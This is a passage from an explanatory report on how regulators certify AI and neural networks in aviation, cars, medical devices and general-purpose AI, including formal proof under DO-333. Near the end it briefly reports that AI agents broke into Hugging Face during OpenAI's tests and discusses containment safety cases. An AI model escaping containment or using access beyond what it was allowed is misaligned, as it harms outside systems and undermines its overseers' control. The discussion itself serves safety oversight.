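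*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus uses proof. For each function in the source code, an engineer writes down what the function may assume about its inputs and what must then be true of its outputs. For a fuel gauge, an engineer might write that any sensor reading r from 0 to 4,095 produces a display of r/40.95 per cent, to within one percentage point. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies this for every permitted reading. On parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport, such proofs replaced the tests of individual functions. The proofs took less effort overall, mainly because they made later changes to the software easier to check.

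Dassault has tried proof on larger units of code, about 50,000 lines each, from the flight controls of its Falcon jets. An automatic method related to interval bounds settled about 85% of a few hundred properties, and theorem provers settled the rest. This work was experimental, and the proofs strengthened an analysis that Dassault had done manually, never by testing.

DO-333 accepts a proof only from a sound method. The formal statement must also be a conservative representation, meaning that anything engineers prove about it is also true of the original. In Joyce's example, a power switch has three possible inputs. An engineer who leaves one out of the model can prove that the power stays off until a particular input arrives, even though the omitted input would also turn it on. Engineers also have to justify a proof's assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

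Most of these proofs concern the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program. Brown, Delseny and colleagues write in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that a proof about the source counts only if the company also shows that compilation preserves the property. They helped draft the supplement and expected testing to remain mandatory for the compiled program and to be the main way of verifying it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that a company using proof must still meet the same objectives for compiled code, plus another on checking the verification itself.

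Engineers still have to load the program onto the target computer and test that the two work together. Airbus tests timing and hardware behaviour at this stage. A proof about the fuel gauge's source code would not reveal that the display updates half a second late, or that the sensor sends its readings in a different format.

### Applying the rules to a network

DO-333 replaces code coverage, which is meaningless for a proof, with four other checks. The altitude adviser can easily pass some of them, but passing doesn't always reveal much about a neural network.

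| What engineers have to show | The altitude adviser |
|---|---|
| They have proved each requirement and justified its assumptions | Possible, though the typed weight needs separate evidence |
| The requirements specify an output for every input | An altitude limit is not enough, because a network that always recommended 10,000 feet would respect it; a limit on the error for every input would be enough |
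| Outputs depend only on the inputs that the design intends | Easy but uninformative, since every input normally affects the recommendation |
| Every piece of code serves a requirement | Easy for the few loops of code, but engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements |

Joyce also reports that the drafters thought it practical to establish coverage for a component either by proof or by test, but not by a mixture. If a verifier returns "unknown" for some of the altitude adviser's inputs and the engineers test those instead, they must measure code coverage in the usual way. For conventional software, measuring coverage is laborious and often reveals missing tests. A neural network can reach full code coverage with one test flight, so this fallback adds almost no evidence.

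ForMuLA, a 2023 joint study by Collins Aerospace and the European aviation regulator, EASA, examined how formal methods could help with learned components. EASA reports that these methods can help check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, which are among its objectives for approval. The partners demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. Engineers of such a network might try to prove, for example, that stronger vibration never lengthens the estimated life.

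The study recommended no particular tool and concluded that the tools needed to scale better. It was a research demonstration on a maintenance function, so it could not show how much weight EASA would give a proof about a system that pilots use in flight.

### What EASA proposes

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, and it translates the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications for aviation.

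The agency classifies a system by how much authority it has and by how severe a failure would be. At AI level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works in a team with one, and at level 3 it acts largely by itself. Severity is graded separately, by design assurance levels A to E. The altitude adviser would be at AI level 1 and design assurance level D, whereas a network that steered an airliner without supervision would be at AI level 3 and design assurance level A. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) gave 2035 as the expected date of the first approvals for level 2 systems and supervised level 3 systems.

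Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that companies would have to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and keep the training, validation and test data independent. They would also have to verify performance and robustness, set measurable performance indicators, and watch for deviations in service. The system could not learn during operation, and the company would have to introduce each retrained version through a controlled change process.

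Proof is one possible way to meet the robustness requirement. In its earlier guidance, EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how well performance carries over to new data, which Bezzecchi and colleagues expect companies to support with a mixture of tests and theory. If the altitude adviser gives a bad recommendation in 100 of 10,000 independent test cases, its long-run error rate is at most about 1.2% with 95% confidence, provided that flights in service resemble the test cases. This bound applies to the average across flights, so all the errors could still occur with heavy aircraft on hot days.

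The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for use on board or in air traffic control. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA's guidance is less strict and allows a company to add other safety measures where it cannot fully explain a model's internal logic. This seems more workable, since a pilot can judge a recommended altitude without understanding the model's weights, but it leaves the agency to decide how much extra protection is enough.

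Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA extended its non-binding guidance to level 3 systems and reinforcement learning.

### The cruise-level network

The FAA has started with individual products and intends to write general rules later. If existing guidance doesn't cover a design, the FAA and the company can agree in an "issue paper" on how the company will show compliance. Collins used this process for its neural network that recommends cruising altitudes.

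Collins deliberately chose a modest function for which it already had a conventional algorithm. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, said at a panel that the goal was to test the route to certification. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's design and operating domain, the source of its training data, and how Collins trained it, including the tools and settings. The white paper also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded this in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet the same assurance requirements as other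 software at its level.

That list does not include formal proof, although Collins has a method for proving limits on the error of such networks, one cell of inputs at a time. Test results were apparently enough at level D, where the pilot makes the decision and a failure has little effect on safety. The case shows that the FAA can accept a neural network under existing rules, but it is a weak precedent for more critical functions, where the standards would be stricter and the pilot less able to compensate for errors.

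Ford also stressed that Collins freezes the network after training, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes tests repeatable and lets an auditor compare the installed version with the tested one. Freezing the network does not ensure that its output is right, and any fault will recur on every flight that meets the same conditions.

### The ceiling at level C

At first, EASA will accept learned components only at level C or below, not at the more critical levels A and B. The company must also train them offline on labelled examples. The draft standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has the same limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee drafting it, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

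The draft's ceiling depends on what a failure could do, however good the evidence is. The draft could cover Daedalean's landing guidance at level C, when it assists a pilot flying by eye, but not at level A, when it guides an autopilot, even if the model's weights are the same. It could not cover the runway-alignment system that GE Aerospace studied for the FAA, because that system is already at level A.

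EASA's reasons for a fixed ceiling are the limited experience with learned components in service and the lack of accepted ways to assure them. These reasons justify caution about a large neural network that processes camera images, because nobody can fully specify its requirements, but they are weaker for a network with five numerical inputs. Cofer of Collins argues that engineers may be able to verify such a network over its whole operating domain. To treat the two differently, regulators would first have to agree on which verifiers to trust and which properties are sufficient. A fixed ceiling is crude, but an authority can apply it without settling those questions.

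The committee had not published the standard by late October 2026. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a June 2026 publication target. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

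The first edition will also leave out human factors, which the committee is addressing separately. This gap matters because the lower assurance levels often depend on people. Daedalean's system, for example, stays at level C only if pilots notice wrong guidance by looking outside.

### Judging the process or the finished network

The FAA also thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the network they install. The agency has described six characteristics that it wants companies to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The questions in the table apply these characteristics to the altitude adviser.

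| Characteristic | Question | Could a proof answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do the recommendations match the correct ones in the data? | No proof needed, because engineers can calculate this |
| Behaviour | What does the network recommend inside and outside its operating domain? | Partly, for specified properties and ranges of inputs |
| Expected error | How large will the error typically be in service? | A proof can give only an upper limit |
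| Level of confidence | How reliable is the statistical assessment of the output? | No |
| Sensitivity | How much does a small change in the wind forecast alter the recommendation? | Yes |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid weights, temperatures and winds? | Not for the network, though software can check the data for gaps |

Work by D'Amour and colleagues supports the FAA's complaint. Retrained copies of one image classifier scored almost equally on ordinary tests but performed differently under some stresses. An auditor could not have determined which copy was better even from a perfect record of the training process.

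Evidence about the process is still necessary, because most of the FAA's characteristics depend on the data. If the slow algorithm that supplied the reference altitudes was wrong for one type of aircraft, a network could reproduce the mistake very precisely. An auditor would find this by checking how the developers produced and reviewed the data. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since the committee described its own approach as performance-based in August 2025.

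Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, warn that a company may have to certify the same network twice, once with the FAA and once with EASA, and that the cost could make the network uneconomic. They want the two agencies to review some early projects together and accept each other's findings. Their employers would benefit, but a joint review would also show whether the agencies reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

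### Road vehicles

In many countries, including Japan and those of the European Union, an authority must approve each type of car under shared UN regulations before manufacturers can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that take over driving in a motorway lane. The manufacturer must explain why its system is free of unreasonable risk. Assessors then audit that explanation and the company's safety management system, which it uses to find and correct hazards. They also test the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report critical incidents.

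In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation that extends this approach to automated driving in general and requires a safety case. The draft went forward for a vote in June. Under the governing treaty, a new regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so the first approvals under it could come in early 2027 at the earliest.

Regulators have to rely mostly on the audit, because official tests are far too short to measure rare failures. By the 3/n rule, a thousand miles of road tests without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than once in about 330 miles. Human drivers have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles on the streets where Waymo operates. A manufacturer could use a proof to support part of its safety case, such as a claim about an emergency-braking layer, but neither regulation makes proof a general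 condition of approval.

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, none of which tests how well a car drives itself. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, can investigate a defect after sale and require a recall. States may add their own permits, as California does for driverless cars.

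Waymo's school bus fault shows the drawback, since the company filed the recall more than three months after it released the faulty software. An auditor working under the UN approach might have asked how Waymo tests old safety features after an update. But the fault arose from an unexpected combination of two functions, and an audit of the company's procedures could easily have missed it too. The two systems would work better together, since approval can stop a careless company before release and recalls deal with faults that nobody foresaw.

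### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled devices after the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. For software that reads scans, the evidence usually includes tests on stored images for which doctors have established the right answer. Comparison with an existing device is a practical way to judge a small change to a familiar design, but a mediocre older device sets a low standard for the new one.

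Retraining used to be awkward under this system because a significant change needs a new submission. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer agree a plan with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and the tests each new version must pass. The manufacturer can then release versions that meet the plan without a new submission.

The details of a test matter more when a company uses it repeatedly. Suppose a plan requires a cancer-detection program to find at least 90% of 500 confirmed cancers. A version that would find only 88% in the long run has about a one in ten chance of passing. If the company produces four such versions and tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. A reviewer should ask how many attempts the plan allows and whether the company must report failures.

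In September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in practice, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports are a poor way to find a gradual loss of accuracy, because a doctor whose patient deteriorates without a warning may never suspect the software. The Michigan researchers found the weakness of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with thousands of patient records.

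### General-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Act sets no maximum failure rate and does not require a formal proof of safety.

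Providers of AI for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit decisions, will have to manage risks and data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. Most will assess their own compliance. Lawmakers have postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the duties apply, much of the evidence about these systems depends on other laws and on what companies volunteer.

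In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. This would move the decision much earlier than in the other sectors. An aviation authority examines a finished network, but before a training run there is no model to verify or test. The safety case would have to rely on the behaviour of earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and the developer's ability to contain and stop it.

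Proof could help most with containment. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a firewall's rules block every connection to an outside address. They would still need to test the actual machines, since the proof would not cover a faulty device or a forgotten connection. Outsiders have good reason to check such claims, because agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a sufficient safety case. A developer that judges its own case has a strong incentive to find it convincing, because rejection would delay its next product.

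The table compares how these authorities treat the different kinds of evidence.

| Sector | Role of proof | Tests required | Field evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, conventional software | Can replace some tests under DO-333 | Integration tests on the target computer | Reports of faults and incidents | FAA or EASA, before use |
| Aviation, neural networks | Optional support, so far at lower assurance levels | Performance and robustness on independent data | Monitoring in service, under EASA's proposal | FAA or EASA, before use |
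| Cars under UN regulations | Optional support for a safety case | Track and public roads | Monitoring and incident reports | National approval authority, before sale |
| Cars in the United States | None required | Federal vehicle standards, but no driving test for automation | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | The manufacturer first, then NHTSA if a defect appears |
| Medical devices in the United States | None required | Usually performance on patient data, compared with an existing device | Reports of deaths and injuries | FDA, before sale |
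| General-purpose AI in the European Union | None required | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests, for the most capable models | Reports of serious incidents | The developer first, with enforcement by the European Commission |
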